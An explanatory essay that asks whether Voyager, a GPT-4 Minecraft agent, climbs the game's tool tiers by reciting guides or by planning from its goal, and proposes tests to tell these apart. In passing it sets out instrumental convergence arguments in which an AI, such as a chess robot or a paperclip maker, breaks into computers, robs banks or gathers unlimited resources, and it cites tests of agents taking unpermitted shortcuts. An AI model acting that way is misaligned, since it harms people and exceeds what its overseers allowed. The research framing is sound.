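# Why Voyager-style Minecraft agents gather what they gather: recited game knowledge or reasoning from a goal

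## Minecraft's tool progression and how Voyager works

Voyager is a program that plays Minecraft by asking a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which task to attempt next and how to carry it out. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) presented it in *Voyager* as the first agent driven by a language model that keeps exploring the game and learning from it without human help. GPT-4 picks each task during play, under a standing instruction to discover as many different things as possible. The instructions urge it towards rare materials and better equipment but don't specify the order in which to get them. Even so, Voyager progressed from wooden tools to stone and then iron ones in all three of its main runs, and to diamond in one of them. Human players usually progress in the same order.

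The cause of that order matters for an argument about advanced AI. An instrumental subgoal is something an agent pursues because it helps with a further goal. Some people who study AI risk expect certain instrumental subgoals to be convergent, meaning that AI systems with very different goals would all pursue them. Materials, money and tools, for example, help with nearly any goal. Voyager looks like a small case of convergence. It is a real one if GPT-4 works back from a goal, finds that it needs iron and therefore sends the agent for iron. But the internet is full of Minecraft guides, and GPT-4 learned from a great deal of internet text. An agent that repeats the guides would fetch iron whether or not iron served its goal, so its behaviour would be poor evidence about AI systems in places where no guide exists. The designers' instructions and software might also account for part of the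 order.

GPT-4 already knew something about Minecraft before it played. *Lomekwi* (2026), a paper on how language-model agents discover tools, uses Voyager as a case study and splits the probability of succeeding at a task into separate probabilities. To obtain rotten flesh, for instance, a player has to come across a zombie and recognise that zombies drop rotten flesh. GPT-4 could have learned the second part in training, but a human player who meets something new in a game has no such prior knowledge.

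### Why each tool leads to the next material

Minecraft takes place in a randomly generated landscape of blocks, which are cubes of materials such as dirt, wood, stone and ore. Players have no compulsory goal. They break blocks (mining) and collect the items that drop, then combine items into new ones using fixed recipes (crafting). A few recipes need only the player's hands, but most need a crafting table. A furnace burns fuel to turn raw ore into metal and cook raw meat (smelting).

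The pickaxe is what gives the game its ladder. Bare hands are enough to take wood from a tree, but a player who breaks stone by hand gets nothing for it. Stone yields usable cobblestone only to a pickaxe, and a wooden one will do. Iron ore yields iron only to a stone pickaxe or better, and diamond ore yields diamonds only to an iron pickaxe or better. Researchers call this order the tech tree. The steps from a tree to a first diamond look like this:

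| To obtain | The player uses up | The player must also have |
|---|---|---|
| 4 planks | 1 log | nothing |
| 4 sticks | 2 planks | nothing |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | nothing |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Cobblestone | a block of stone | wooden pickaxe |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 cobblestone, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Furnace | 8 cobblestone | crafting table |
| Raw iron | a block of iron ore | stone pickaxe |
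| Iron ingot | 1 raw iron, some fuel | furnace |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 iron ingots, 2 sticks | crafting table |
| Diamond | a block of diamond ore | iron pickaxe |

A dependency graph shows the same rules visually. Each item is a point, and an arrow runs from each required item to the item it helps obtain. Arrows run to the wooden pickaxe from planks, sticks and the crafting table, and one runs from the pickaxe to cobblestone.

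Someone who wants a diamond can follow the arrows backwards and add up the bill. The three pickaxes take six sticks between them. Sticks come in fours, so that means two batches, or four planks. The crafting table takes another four planks and the wooden pickaxe three, which makes eleven, and three logs supply twelve. The stone pickaxe and the furnace together take eleven cobblestone, and the iron pickaxe takes three ingots. Wang and colleagues wrote out this very route by hand for one of their comparison experiments. Their list has ten tasks and the same amounts: three logs, eleven cobblestone, three iron ore, one diamond. (It leaves out fuel for the furnace.)

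The graph only partly determines the order of these steps. A player can build the furnace before or after the stone pickaxe, but cannot mine iron before making the stone pickaxe. Many items, such as a stone shovel or an iron sword, are useful but don't give access to new materials. Players also don't have to advance through the tools at all, and could spend a whole game collecting flowers and fish.

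The progression continues past diamond tools, since a diamond pickaxe can mine obsidian, a hard rock that forms where water meets lava. Players build a frame of obsidian and light it with flint and steel to open a portal to the Nether, an underworld with its own materials. They need some of those materials to reach the last region, the End, and fight the Ender Dragon. Killing the dragon rolls the credits and is the closest thing Minecraft has to an ending.

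### One cycle of Voyager

Voyager repeats one cycle for as long as it runs. In this cycle, GPT-4 proposes tasks, writes code and judges the result, with a separate prompt for each job.

The cycle starts with the automatic curriculum, which chooses the next task. The software assembles a prompt from the designers' instructions, a description of the agent's situation, and lists of the tasks it has completed and failed so far. The description includes details such as the agent's inventory, its equipment, the blocks within 32 blocks of it and the time of day. Some details are added only later. Nearby creatures, for example, appear after five completed tasks, and health and hunger after fifteen. From the fifteenth task on, the prompt also contains questions and answers about Minecraft written by a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, with a Minecraft wiki as an optional source. GPT-4 replies with a few words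 of reasoning and a single short task, of the form "craft one of this" or "mine three of that".

Suppose the task is to craft a stone shovel, which needs one cobblestone and two sticks. Voyager calls GPT-4 a second time to get a program that will do it. The prompt contains the task, the agent's situation, up to five of its earlier programs that seem relevant, and ready-made functions for finding, mining, crafting, smelting and fighting. These functions are built on Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library for controlling Minecraft characters, and they handle most of the physical work. For example, one line of code sends the character to the nearest suitable blocks and digs them out. GPT-4 works from text, without ever seeing the screen, and writes the program in JavaScript.

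The software then runs the program and returns the results to GPT-4. These include environment feedback, the text that the game software produces as the program acts. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the feedback on the shovel shows that the agent lacks two sticks and needs two more planks to make them. GPT-4 rewrites the program to check for sticks, then planks, and to cut down a tree if both are missing. The software also returns any errors in the code itself. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft, the error message led it to make a wooden axe from acacia planks instead.

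After each run, another call to GPT-4 acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's new situation, decides whether the agent succeeded, and if not, suggests what to do. The critic relies mostly on the inventory, so it treats rotten flesh there as proof that the agent has killed a zombie.

If the critic judges the task complete, the software adds the program to the skill library, which stores programs that worked. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and the software converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that later searches can find programs for similar tasks. New programs can call old ones. For example, a routine for mining cobblestone can call the stored routine for making a wooden pickaxe, so the library comes to contain parts of the dependency graph as working code. If four rounds of writing and running code fail, the software records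 the task as a failure and gets a different one from the curriculum. GPT-4 may propose the failed task again later. The character loses little when it dies, since it comes back to life nearby with its inventory intact.

GPT-4 does not change during this cycle. Wang and colleagues used it only through OpenAI's commercial interface and did not train its weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned. The programs, task lists, and items in the character's bag that accumulate during a run are all outside the model. So any understanding of Minecraft that GPT-4 shows in its first proposal comes from its training or from the prompt, and anything it learns by playing has to reach it as text.

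### Results in 2023

Wang and colleagues measured speed in prompting iterations, each of which is one round of asking the model for code and running it. A task can use up to four iterations. They ran each method three times and allowed 160 iterations per run, enough for at least 40 tasks. Voyager collected an average of 63 different items (63, 58 and 67 in the three runs), counting everything from dirt and cooked cod to iron armour.

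The Voyager paper compares Voyager with adapted versions of three general-purpose designs for language-model agents, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. Each agent had to explore the world and get as many items as possible. Voyager found 3.3 times as many items as the best of the three, AutoGPT, which breaks a large goal into subgoals and works through them. ReAct and Reflexion never made a tool. The figures below are the average number of iterations each agent needed to reach a tier of tools, with the standard deviation.

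| First tool of | Voyager | AutoGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 ± 2 (3 runs of 3) | 92 ± 72 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 94 ± 72 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 135 ± 103 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3) | none |

Voyager had iron tools after about an eighth of its allotted prompting iterations. Only one of its three runs reached diamond, and the tool it made was a sword, which doesn't unlock any new material. Three runs per method are too few to reliably estimate how often Voyager reaches diamond.

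AutoGPT had no automatic curriculum and still made iron tools, though much more slowly than Voyager. Wang and colleagues report that all three AutoGPT runs reached iron tools, but their list of items for one run includes no tools. If those are the same runs, one of the two records is wrong.

### Later agents of the same kind

Before 2023, most Minecraft agents learned to play by trial and error or from recorded video. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes the shift since then to language models that plan without any training on the task, and sees the models' fixed knowledge as the basic limit on such agents. Voyager-style agents belong to this newer group. In these agents, a language model proposes its own next tasks in an open-ended game and writes or selects the actions to carry them out.

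According to *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (2026), Voyager's skills are programs that the model wrote, whereas people wrote the 47 skills of ADAM and the 183 of ODYSSEY, two successors published in 2025. *VoyagerVision* (2025) extended Voyager with images so that it could attempt building tasks. According to that paper, the original curriculum prompt concentrates on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond, because GPT-4 could not process images.

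Parts of Voyager's design have spread beyond games. *EvoSkill* (2026) names Voyager's skill library as a forerunner of Agent Skills, a common format in which a folder of instructions and scripts gives an AI agent a new ability. People still write most of these folders by hand. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) observes that code generation, feedback from running code and even skill management are now ordinary features of coding agents. A developer can therefore put a general coding agent into a game without building much of what Wang and colleagues had to build.

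In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to take knowledge of the game out of the test. They started from 3,382 Minecraft tasks and used a language model to discard those that depend on rules peculiar to the game, such as odd crafting recipes. They combined the remaining 1,497 into longer tasks with unstated prerequisites. The best model they tried, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of the single-step tasks but only 24% of the multi-step ones. The agents also had to interpret images, so poor planning may not be the only cause of the drop.

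*OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun of Voyager with newer models. Its agents have no curriculum module. Each agent sets its own goal every morning of game time, and groups of three share what they learn. Over 30 game days, 24 of 30 agents made diamond tools, 6 obtained obsidian and 4 entered the Nether. In a stripped-down version with no lasting memory or skill library, 16 of 30 agents still reached diamond. With a re-implemented Voyager, only 1 of 30 did, and there were 229 deaths per agent, often in the same spot and for the same reason. The conditions were harsher than in 2023, though. The difficulty was set to "hard", and the interface lacked the ready-made routines for gathering and smelting that the original Voyager could call. All the runs were in the same world.

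The result from the stripped-down agents is more informative, because they reached diamond without a curriculum prompt or a library. Yuan and colleagues started every agent with no notes in its knowledge stores, but the underlying language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, still had whatever it had learned about Minecraft in training.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), which cites Voyager, reports that a team of agents had beaten the game by October 2026. The agents ran on a version of Gemini 4, a language model from Google.

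## How planning from a goal can be told apart from reciting a known order

The idea that AI systems with very different goals would all gather resources is older than language-model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that persist unless explicitly counteracted, including a drive to acquire resources. The usual example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power would help it find better moves, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) concluded that the robot would try to get both, and that this harmless-looking goal could lead it to break into computers and rob banks.

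In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named this the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some things raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His candidates are survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent that moves up Minecraft's tool tiers acquires both technology and resources.

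The thesis is that certain things are useful for many goals, and that agents will recognise this usefulness and act on it. Minecraft's dependency graph establishes the first part without any agent, because iron goes into buckets, shears, shields, four pieces of armour and five kinds of tool. The second part is a prediction that Bostrom bases on intelligence. His paper roughly defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so an agent that mines iron out of something like habit does not confirm the prediction. The online article *Instrumental convergence* similarly ties the thesis to consequentialism, meaning choosing actions for their results.

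Bostrom also disliked the word "drive". Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to file. They would have no reason to file if taxes were abolished.

Some philosophers doubt the convergence prediction even for ideal planners. Gallow uses decision theory to argue that randomly picked desires only bias an agent towards particular choices, without guaranteeing them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises this objection but still builds on convergence as an established result. In Bostrom's own version, agents may do better not to gather resources if getting them takes too much effort or if they can't turn them into anything useful. For example, a Minecraft player who only wants flowers has little reason to dig for iron.

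### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Recitation is the simplest explanation for the order in which Voyager gathers materials. GPT-4 learned by predicting text, so if the last completed task in the curriculum prompt is "craft a wooden pickaxe", the model only has to continue a familiar list, and the likely next item is mining cobblestone. The result looks purposeful because the people who wrote the Minecraft guides were pursuing goals. Wang and colleagues did not present Voyager as evidence of convergence. They wrote that the curriculum "capitalizes on the internet-scale knowledge contained within GPT-4", which fits recitation well but also fits planning that uses remembered facts.

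The explanation at the other end is that GPT-4 chooses what to gather by reasoning entirely from its goal. Voyager's goal is variety, so an iron ingot is more useful than a flower because it leads to a dozen new items. GPT-4 also has to fit its proposals to the situation. Wang and colleagues wanted an agent that starts in a desert to collect sand and cactus before iron, and a fixed list couldn't make that adjustment. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 would do just as well in an unfamiliar game if someone told it the rules or let it discover them.

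A model could also fall between these cases, recalling the recipes but working out the plan. It has learned from training text that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe and that a bucket takes three ingots, and it combines these facts to suit its goal. This is real instrumental reasoning, so it would support Bostrom's prediction, but only for subjects that the training text covers. It would not show that the model can find out what is useful somewhere new.

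Voyager's designers instructed it to look for rare materials and better equipment, which complicates all of these explanations. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), a paper on the language model OLMo-3, uses a second model to judge convergent behaviour and tells it to look for intermediate goals "that were not explicitly requested". By that standard, some of Voyager's gathering would not count as convergence even if GPT-4 had used reasoning every time it decided to gather iron.

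### Why the order of tasks cannot settle the question

A planner can be defined precisely. It takes a goal *g*, which is a list of items and amounts, an inventory *I*, and a believed dependency graph *G*. For each item, *G* gives the ingredients that the recipe uses up, the equipment it requires, and how many items it yields. To get *n* of an item *x*, the planner does the following:

1. If the inventory already holds *n* of *x*, set them aside. Nothing is missing.
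2. Otherwise, divide the shortfall by the recipe's yield and round up. This is the number of times to carry out the recipe.
3. Apply the whole procedure to each piece of required equipment, and then to each ingredient in the amount that those repetitions use.
4. Add "obtain *x*" to the plan and return any leftovers to the inventory.

Items with no prerequisites, such as logs, end the search. The plan lists each item after its prerequisites because step 3 comes before step 4.

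Given an empty inventory and the goal of one iron pickaxe, the procedure returns the familiar list of three logs, eleven cobblestone and three raw iron, not counting fuel. A planner that discarded the leftovers in step 4 would craft fresh sticks for each pickaxe and cut a fresh log for each batch of planks, so it would need five logs instead of three.

The amounts in the ten-task list that Wang and colleagues wrote by hand match these material requirements, but they could have been either calculated or copied from a guide.

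A reciter has a stored list *L* and proposes the first entry it has not completed. Its answer depends only on *L* and *I*, while the planner's depends on *g*, *G* and *I*. When the goal is a diamond, the rules are the ordinary ones and *L* comes from a good guide, both produce the same tasks in the same order, with the same quantities. So a record of an agent going from wood to iron cannot distinguish them, even if the run is repeated many times.

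Choosing another goal doesn't necessarily help tell the two apart either. An agent that has to make two buckets and a pair of shears needs eight iron ingots (three for each bucket, two for the shears), a furnace, and a wooden and a stone pickaxe. This again takes three logs, for nine planks, and eleven cobblestone. Up to the third ingot, the planner and the reciter do the same things. The reciter then spends its three ingots on an iron pickaxe, which the goal doesn't require, while the planner goes back for five more. The long shared beginning makes iron convergent in Minecraft, but it also hides the difference between the explanations.

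Wrong beliefs about the game don't rule out planning, because a planner works from the dependency graph it believes is correct. Voyager's curriculum sometimes included crafting a copper sword, which did not exist in the game. A planner might propose one after inferring from iron and golden swords that any metal can be made into a sword.

### Five tests and what each explanation predicts

A planner's answer depends on the goal, the graph and the inventory, so an experimenter can test for planning by changing one of them while keeping the model and its training the same.

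| Test | Recitation predicts | Recalled recipes and a worked-out plan predict | Full goal-derived reasoning predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the goal | the usual tool ladder | only what the new goal requires | only what the new goal requires |
| Change recipes without saying so | the old order, with repeated failures | a sound plan for the old recipes, and relapses into them after failures | early mistakes, then a corrected plan |
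| State the new rules in the prompt | the old order | a sound plan, with errors where a remembered recipe replaces a stated one | a sound plan |
| Replace item names with invented ones | no usable order | no usable plan unless the prompt gives the rules | a sound plan after reading or discovering the rules |
| Supply enough of everything the goal requires | a move to the next tool on the ladder | an end to gathering for that goal | an end to gathering for that goal |

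Changing an agent's goal or giving it enough materials can reveal that it is reciting a known order. Neither test can show whether it depends on remembered recipes, because those recipes are correct in the ordinary game. Testing that requires changing the game's rules or the names of its items.

The goal test resembles instrumental devaluation, a test that psychologists use on animals and people. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes the distinction behind it. Habitual behaviour is relatively insensitive to the value of its goal, while goal-directed behaviour selects actions by their outcomes. In one such test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and sees whether it keeps pressing. The Minecraft equivalent is to make iron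 useless and see whether the agent still mines it.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, built a similar contrast into tests of AI agents doing office-style computer work. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as moving credits from another team's budget. In two of the conditions the agent has permission to take the shortcut, but the shortcut helps with the task in only one. The difference in how the agent behaves therefore measures the effect of usefulness separately from permission. The researchers wanted such controls because an action that looks instrumental may come from ambiguous instructions or learned associations. Both problems also apply to Minecraft agents, whose prompts ask for resources and whose training text includes many guides.

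A new goal has to be unusual as well as different. Players have written guides to making bread and buckets, so an agent that switches from the diamond route to the bread route may only be reciting a different guide. Odd combinations and amounts, such as the two buckets and the shears, are better because it is unlikely that anyone has published the total materials needed. The experimenter also has to change the goal in the standing instructions, because an agent still told to get better tools has a reason to make an iron pickaxe whatever its new goal is.

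Replacing item names with made-up words removes common-sense hints as well as the link to memorized guides. The word "furnace" suggests heat and "pickaxe" suggests breaking rock, and a newcomer to the game would use those hints. If an agent does worse when furnaces are called "blickets", part of the drop comes from losing the hints, so the result overstates how much the agent relies on recitation.

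Whether an agent stops gathering once it has enough is the hardest result to interpret. Bostrom argued that even a goal as limited as making 32 paperclips could lead an agent to acquire resources without limit. If it wants to be as certain as possible that it has made 32, it could always use more resources for another check, as long as it can do so without giving up anything else it cares about. So an agent that keeps gathering is not necessarily reciting. This explanation is weaker in Minecraft, where the inventory gives an exact count and leaves little to check. The agent may also just be repeating itself. Everitt and colleagues found that language models can get stuck in a loop when a task calls for the same output again and again, so an agent may mine its fortieth piece of iron mainly because it has just mined thirty-nine. What the agent gathers is more informative than whether it keeps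 gathering, because an agent reciting the usual order would move on to diamond, while one stuck in a loop would just mine more iron.

### The counterfactual-task method

The best-known altered-rules test for language models is from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023). *Reasoning or Reciting?* took eleven kinds of task that models do well and changed the conditions while keeping the reasoning procedure the same. Addition moved from base 10 to base 9. Python became a made-up language that was identical except that it counted list positions from one instead of zero. In chess, knights and bishops swapped starting places, and the model had to decide whether an opening was legal. The paper calls the usual conditions the default world and the changed ones counterfactual worlds. A model should do about equally well in both if it has learned a general procedure, and worse in the counterfactual worlds if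 it has learned only the familiar case.

A model might also fail because it misunderstood the new conditions. Wu and colleagues therefore added a much simpler question, called a comprehension check, to each task. For base 9, they asked for the number that follows a given number, since a model still working in base 10 would get some of these wrong. In a Minecraft version, a tester would ask the agent what a stone pickaxe requires under the new rules before asking for a plan. If the agent answers correctly and then collects the old ingredients, it has understood the rule but failed to use it.

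The models mostly did better than chance in the counterfactual worlds but consistently and substantially worse than in the default ones. Including up to sixteen worked additions in the prompt narrowed the gap, but it remained substantial in bases 9, 11 and 16. All four models date from early 2023, so the size of these drops is weak evidence about the models of 2026. The drops are directly relevant to Voyager, however, because Wu and colleagues tested the same March 2023 version of GPT-4 that Wang and colleagues used for their main runs.

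Wu and colleagues argued that reasoning and reciting are not mutually exclusive. Tasks that were hard in the default world were generally hard in the counterfactual one too, which suggests some shared ability. Models also did better in counterfactual worlds that are more common in text. For example, they added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. An altered Minecraft recipe is therefore a weaker test if it matches an older version of the game or a popular modification, because players have written about those too.

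A drop in performance in the altered world can also overstate how much an agent relies on recitation. The new task may be harder, as base 11 arguably is with its extra digit, so changed recipes should keep the number of steps and the total amount of material roughly the same. Wu and colleagues discuss a subtler case, in which a musician has to name a note of a melody in an unfamiliar key. The musician may recall the tune in its usual key and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. An agent could likewise recall the standard order of tools and adjust the steps that changed. It would probably do well after one change and badly after ten, so an experimenter who alters a single recipe may mistake this adjustment for planning from the goal.

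Experimenters have since altered the rules of Minecraft and also of Crafter, a simpler two-dimensional game with a similar tool ladder.

### Measuring goal-directedness

A separate line of research tries to measure how strongly a language model pursues a goal. Everitt and colleagues defined goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

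goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random actions) ÷ (best result that its abilities allow − result of random actions)

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose a model's knowledge of recipes and skill at arithmetic should let it finish 80% of iron-pickaxe runs, and random play finishes none. If it finishes 40%, its score is 0.5. The division is meant to keep a model from scoring low or high just because it is weak or strong.

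Everitt and colleagues estimated models' ability from subtasks. In one experiment, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from blocks whose heights it could measure only roughly. They first tested how well it estimated the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it estimated equally well during the full task. Most of the models, which they ran in March and April 2025, did worse than these simulations. These models took fewer measurements when measuring was only a step towards building a tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

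The same method would help with Minecraft agents, since an agent may know every recipe and still fail to plan. But the score cannot identify recitation, because an agent that recites the right guide for its goal gets full marks. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a definition that may have a similar problem. It calls an agent's behaviour goal-directed if the behaviour is close to optimal for many reward functions that give rewards only rarely, and it tests the idea in small artificial environments. Climbing the tool ladder is close to optimal for many Minecraft goals, whether or not the agent has any of them. With either measure, the game's rules have to be altered to find out whether the agent recited its plan or reasoned it out.

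### Human players learn from guides too

One objection is that this standard is unfair. Most human players also learn the order of tools from wikis, videos or friends, and we don't conclude that they can't plan. By the same reasoning, remembering that iron requires a stone pickaxe shouldn't count against GPT-4.

The objection is right about where the facts come from. Bostrom's thesis requires an agent to recognise that iron is useful for its goal, but it can learn this from a book just as well as by trial and error. Remembered recipes combined with real planning would therefore support the thesis. Typical human players adapt what they know to their goal and to the game's rules. Someone who wants only shears stops after a couple of ingots, and someone who installs a modification that changes the recipes reads the new ones and adjusts. A player who follows a checklist for a first diamond without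 thinking is reciting, and the tests would show that too.

Guides are a kind of evidence for convergence. They recommend iron to everyone partly because human players with many different plans found that they needed it. An agent that repeats the guides adds no independent evidence.

People may also do worse under unfamiliar rules, so a drop in an agent's performance does not by itself prove recitation. Wu and colleagues hypothesized that people with little time would lose some accuracy on counterfactual tasks but could recover it given enough time to reason and revise. They did not test this on people. A Minecraft experiment could give an agent several attempts with feedback after the recipes change, and have people play the same altered game for comparison.

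## What the designers' prompts and software tell the agent to gather

Voyager gathers some things because its designers told it to, so explaining that gathering requires no theory about GPT-4's reasoning. Wang and colleagues published the six standing prompts that Voyager sends to OpenAI's models, so anyone can check how much of the tool ladder they contain. Three go to GPT-4, one for each of its jobs, and three go to GPT-3.5.

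### The curriculum prompt

The prompt for choosing tasks is written as a message from the character to GPT-4. It opens with the character's "ultimate goal", which is to discover as many different things as it can, complete as many different tasks as it can, and "become the best Minecraft player in the world". The body of the Voyager paper mentions only the discovery part, and the rest is in the appendix.

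Minecraft has no ranking, so the goal of being the best player doesn't imply a list of required items. GPT-4 could only interpret that goal from what players admire, which it learned from their writing, so this part of the goal depends more on recall. A planner could reason from the goal of variety, though, by working out which materials make the most new items available.

Next comes a template for the character's situation, which includes a few instructions of its own. GPT-4 should tell the character to put on better armour if it is carrying any, and to open chests that it hasn't looked into. The software lists failed tasks under a heading that describes them as too hard. Then come eight rules, which in shortened form are:

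1. Act as a mentor, and choose the next task according to the character's progress so far.
2. Be specific about which resources to collect, which items to craft or which creatures to kill.
3. Answer with one short phrase, such as "mine", "craft", "smelt", "kill" or "cook" with a quantity and a thing, or "equip" with an item.
4. Avoid tasks that are too hard for the character's present resources and skills.
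5. Choose something novel and interesting. The character should look for rare resources, upgrade its equipment and tools with better materials, and not keep doing the same thing.
6. Repeat a task only if the character needs more resources for a more difficult one.
7. Don't propose building or digging a shelter, even at night, because the character wants to explore.
8. Avoid tasks that nobody could verify from the character's status. This rules out placing, building, planting and trading.

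The designers ask for better materials and warn against tasks that are too hard, which comes close to asking the agent to work up through Minecraft's tool tiers. An agent that knew the tiers and followed both rules would progress through them in the usual order. But the designers never name the tiers in this prompt, so GPT-4 has to supply them.

In the rule about repeating tasks, the designers tell GPT-4 that the character may have to collect more resources to complete harder tasks. Bostrom's thesis predicts that intelligent agents will do this instrumental reasoning on their own, but Voyager's designers put it in the prompt.

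The sample phrases also favor tasks that yield items. Mining, crafting, smelting and cooking all add something to the character's inventory, and killing a creature usually does too. The list ends with "etc.", so GPT-4 could propose something else, but none of the samples involves travelling somewhere, making a map or watching an animal.

The bans take away most of the alternatives. Human players spend much of their time on houses, farms and trade with villagers, which use a lot of material without always needing better tools. The designers banned such tasks because checking them can require seeing the screen, which GPT-4 couldn't do. Voyager did build a house and a Nether portal when Wang and colleagues had humans either criticise each attempt or divide the job into small steps. The ban on planting goes further than the critic needed, since in one example in its prompt, the critic confirms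 that the character has planted a wheat seed by finding farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks.

Survival gives Voyager little reason to gather either. GPT-4 may not propose a shelter, and the character keeps its belongings when it dies. In the instructions for the public code, Wang and colleagues have users create the world on the "Peaceful" difficulty, in which monsters normally don't appear and players don't go hungry. (The items from the paper's runs include gunpowder and rotten flesh, so those runs were probably not peaceful throughout.)

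The curriculum prompt ends with a sample answer in which the inventory is empty, so the character should chop down a tree for wood, and the task is to obtain a log. A character in a new world also has an empty inventory, so the prompt gives GPT-4 a correct first task. GPT-4 would very likely have started with wood anyway, since almost everything else depends on it, but Voyager's first log isn't evidence of that. The sample reasoning also goes from the inventory to the task without mentioning a goal, although GPT-4 doesn't have to copy that pattern.

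### The warm-up schedule

Until the agent has completed seven tasks, the software shows GPT-4 only a core inventory of what the character is carrying. According to the paper, this consists of logs, planks, sticks, crafting tables, furnaces, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes. Nearly all of these are tools or things players use to make tools. If the character has collected logs, wheat seeds, feathers and wool, the software shows GPT-4 only the logs.

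The rest of the description arrives in stages:

| Tasks completed | What the software adds to the curriculum prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | core inventory, equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | nearby creatures |
| 7 | full inventory |
| 10 | biome (the type of terrain), other blocks seen recently |
| 15 | health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers about the game |

Wang and colleagues call this a warm-up schedule and say it lets the agent start with basic skills and progress to more intricate and diverse ones. It orders tasks without naming any. A model that isn't shown the hunger bar is less likely to choose to gather food, and one that is shown mostly wood and sticks is likely to choose to make a pickaxe.

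The schedule also limits how far GPT-4 can fit its early proposals to the surroundings. The prompt omits the biome for the first ten tasks, so GPT-4 would have to recognise a desert, for example, from nearby blocks such as sand and cactus. It could do that easily, so the schedule makes other choices less likely without preventing them. How much less likely is unknown, because Wang and colleagues used the same schedule in all their experiments and have no run with the full inventory visible from the start.

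### The question-and-answer step

After fifteen tasks, the curriculum prompt also contains a short briefing about Minecraft. GPT-3.5 reads the character's situation and writes five to ten questions, each with a "concept" that serves as a search term. The software can use the concept to find the most relevant page of a Minecraft wiki. GPT-3.5 then answers each question from that page, if there is one, and from its own knowledge, and should answer "Unknown" if it doesn't know. The software puts the questions and answers at the top of GPT-4's prompt.

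The designers gave GPT-3.5 sample questions to imitate. Some are about the surroundings, such as what ores a sparse jungle contains or how to defeat a creeper (a monster that explodes). Others follow the order in which players upgrade their tools: how to make a wooden pickaxe, what benefits a stone pickaxe has over a wooden one, how to use a furnace to upgrade equipment, and how to get diamond ore. If the character has just crafted a wooden pickaxe, the designers suggest that GPT-3.5 ask which tasks people recommend next.

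These questions serve different kinds of reasoning. The answer to "How to obtain a diamond ore?" gives a dependency that a planner can use for any goal involving diamonds. The question about what to do after a wooden pickaxe doesn't mention a goal, and its answer is the next step in a guide. If GPT-4 then proposes mining cobblestone, it may only be repeating what GPT-3.5 recalled or a wiki editor advised.

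Wang and colleagues say that the wiki is optional because GPT-3.5 already understands the game's mechanics well, and that an outside source would be more useful for a subject GPT-3.5 had not met in training. So they expected the briefing to work by recall, but that expectation does not show how accurate the models' recipe knowledge is. They do not say whether their main runs used the wiki.

The briefing can't explain how Voyager got from wood to stone tools. GPT-3.5's answers enter GPT-4's curriculum prompt only after fifteen completed tasks. Each task takes at least one prompting iteration, and Voyager had stone tools after about 11 iterations, too few for any of the three runs to have completed fifteen tasks. Iron tools came after 21 iterations on average, late enough for the briefing to have played a part in some runs.

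GPT-3.5 also writes general suggestions on how to carry out the chosen task, and GPT-4 receives them when it writes code and when it judges the result. The suggestions can affect which ingredients the character collects along the way, but GPT-3.5 writes them after the task has been chosen.

### Recipe facts in the prompts and the game's messages

The prompts for writing code and judging results contain more of the game's rules than the curriculum prompt does. Many of these rules are in comments beside the example functions. The comments show how to call a function and incidentally include a recipe.

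| Fact about the game | Where the designers put it | Which model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with nothing should get a log from a tree | sample answer | GPT-4, choosing tasks |
| Two logs make eight planks | comment in the example code | GPT-4, writing code |
| A wooden pickaxe takes three planks, two sticks and a crafting table | sample verdict | GPT-4, judging results |
| Mining stone gives cobblestone | comment in the example code | GPT-4, writing code |
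| Iron ore is usually underground | comment in the example code | GPT-4, writing code |
| Mining iron ore gives raw iron | sample verdict | GPT-4, judging results |
| A furnace turns one raw iron into one ingot, using fuel | comment in the example code | GPT-4, writing code |
| A wooden pickaxe can mine stone | sample description of a program | GPT-3.5, describing programs |

The table covers much of the route to iron, but none of the six prompts includes the rule that mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe or that mining diamond ore takes an iron one. The closest is a sample verdict about a character that has a stone pickaxe and five pieces of raw iron. GPT-4 had to know these rules already, get them from GPT-3.5 or the wiki, or learn them by failing.

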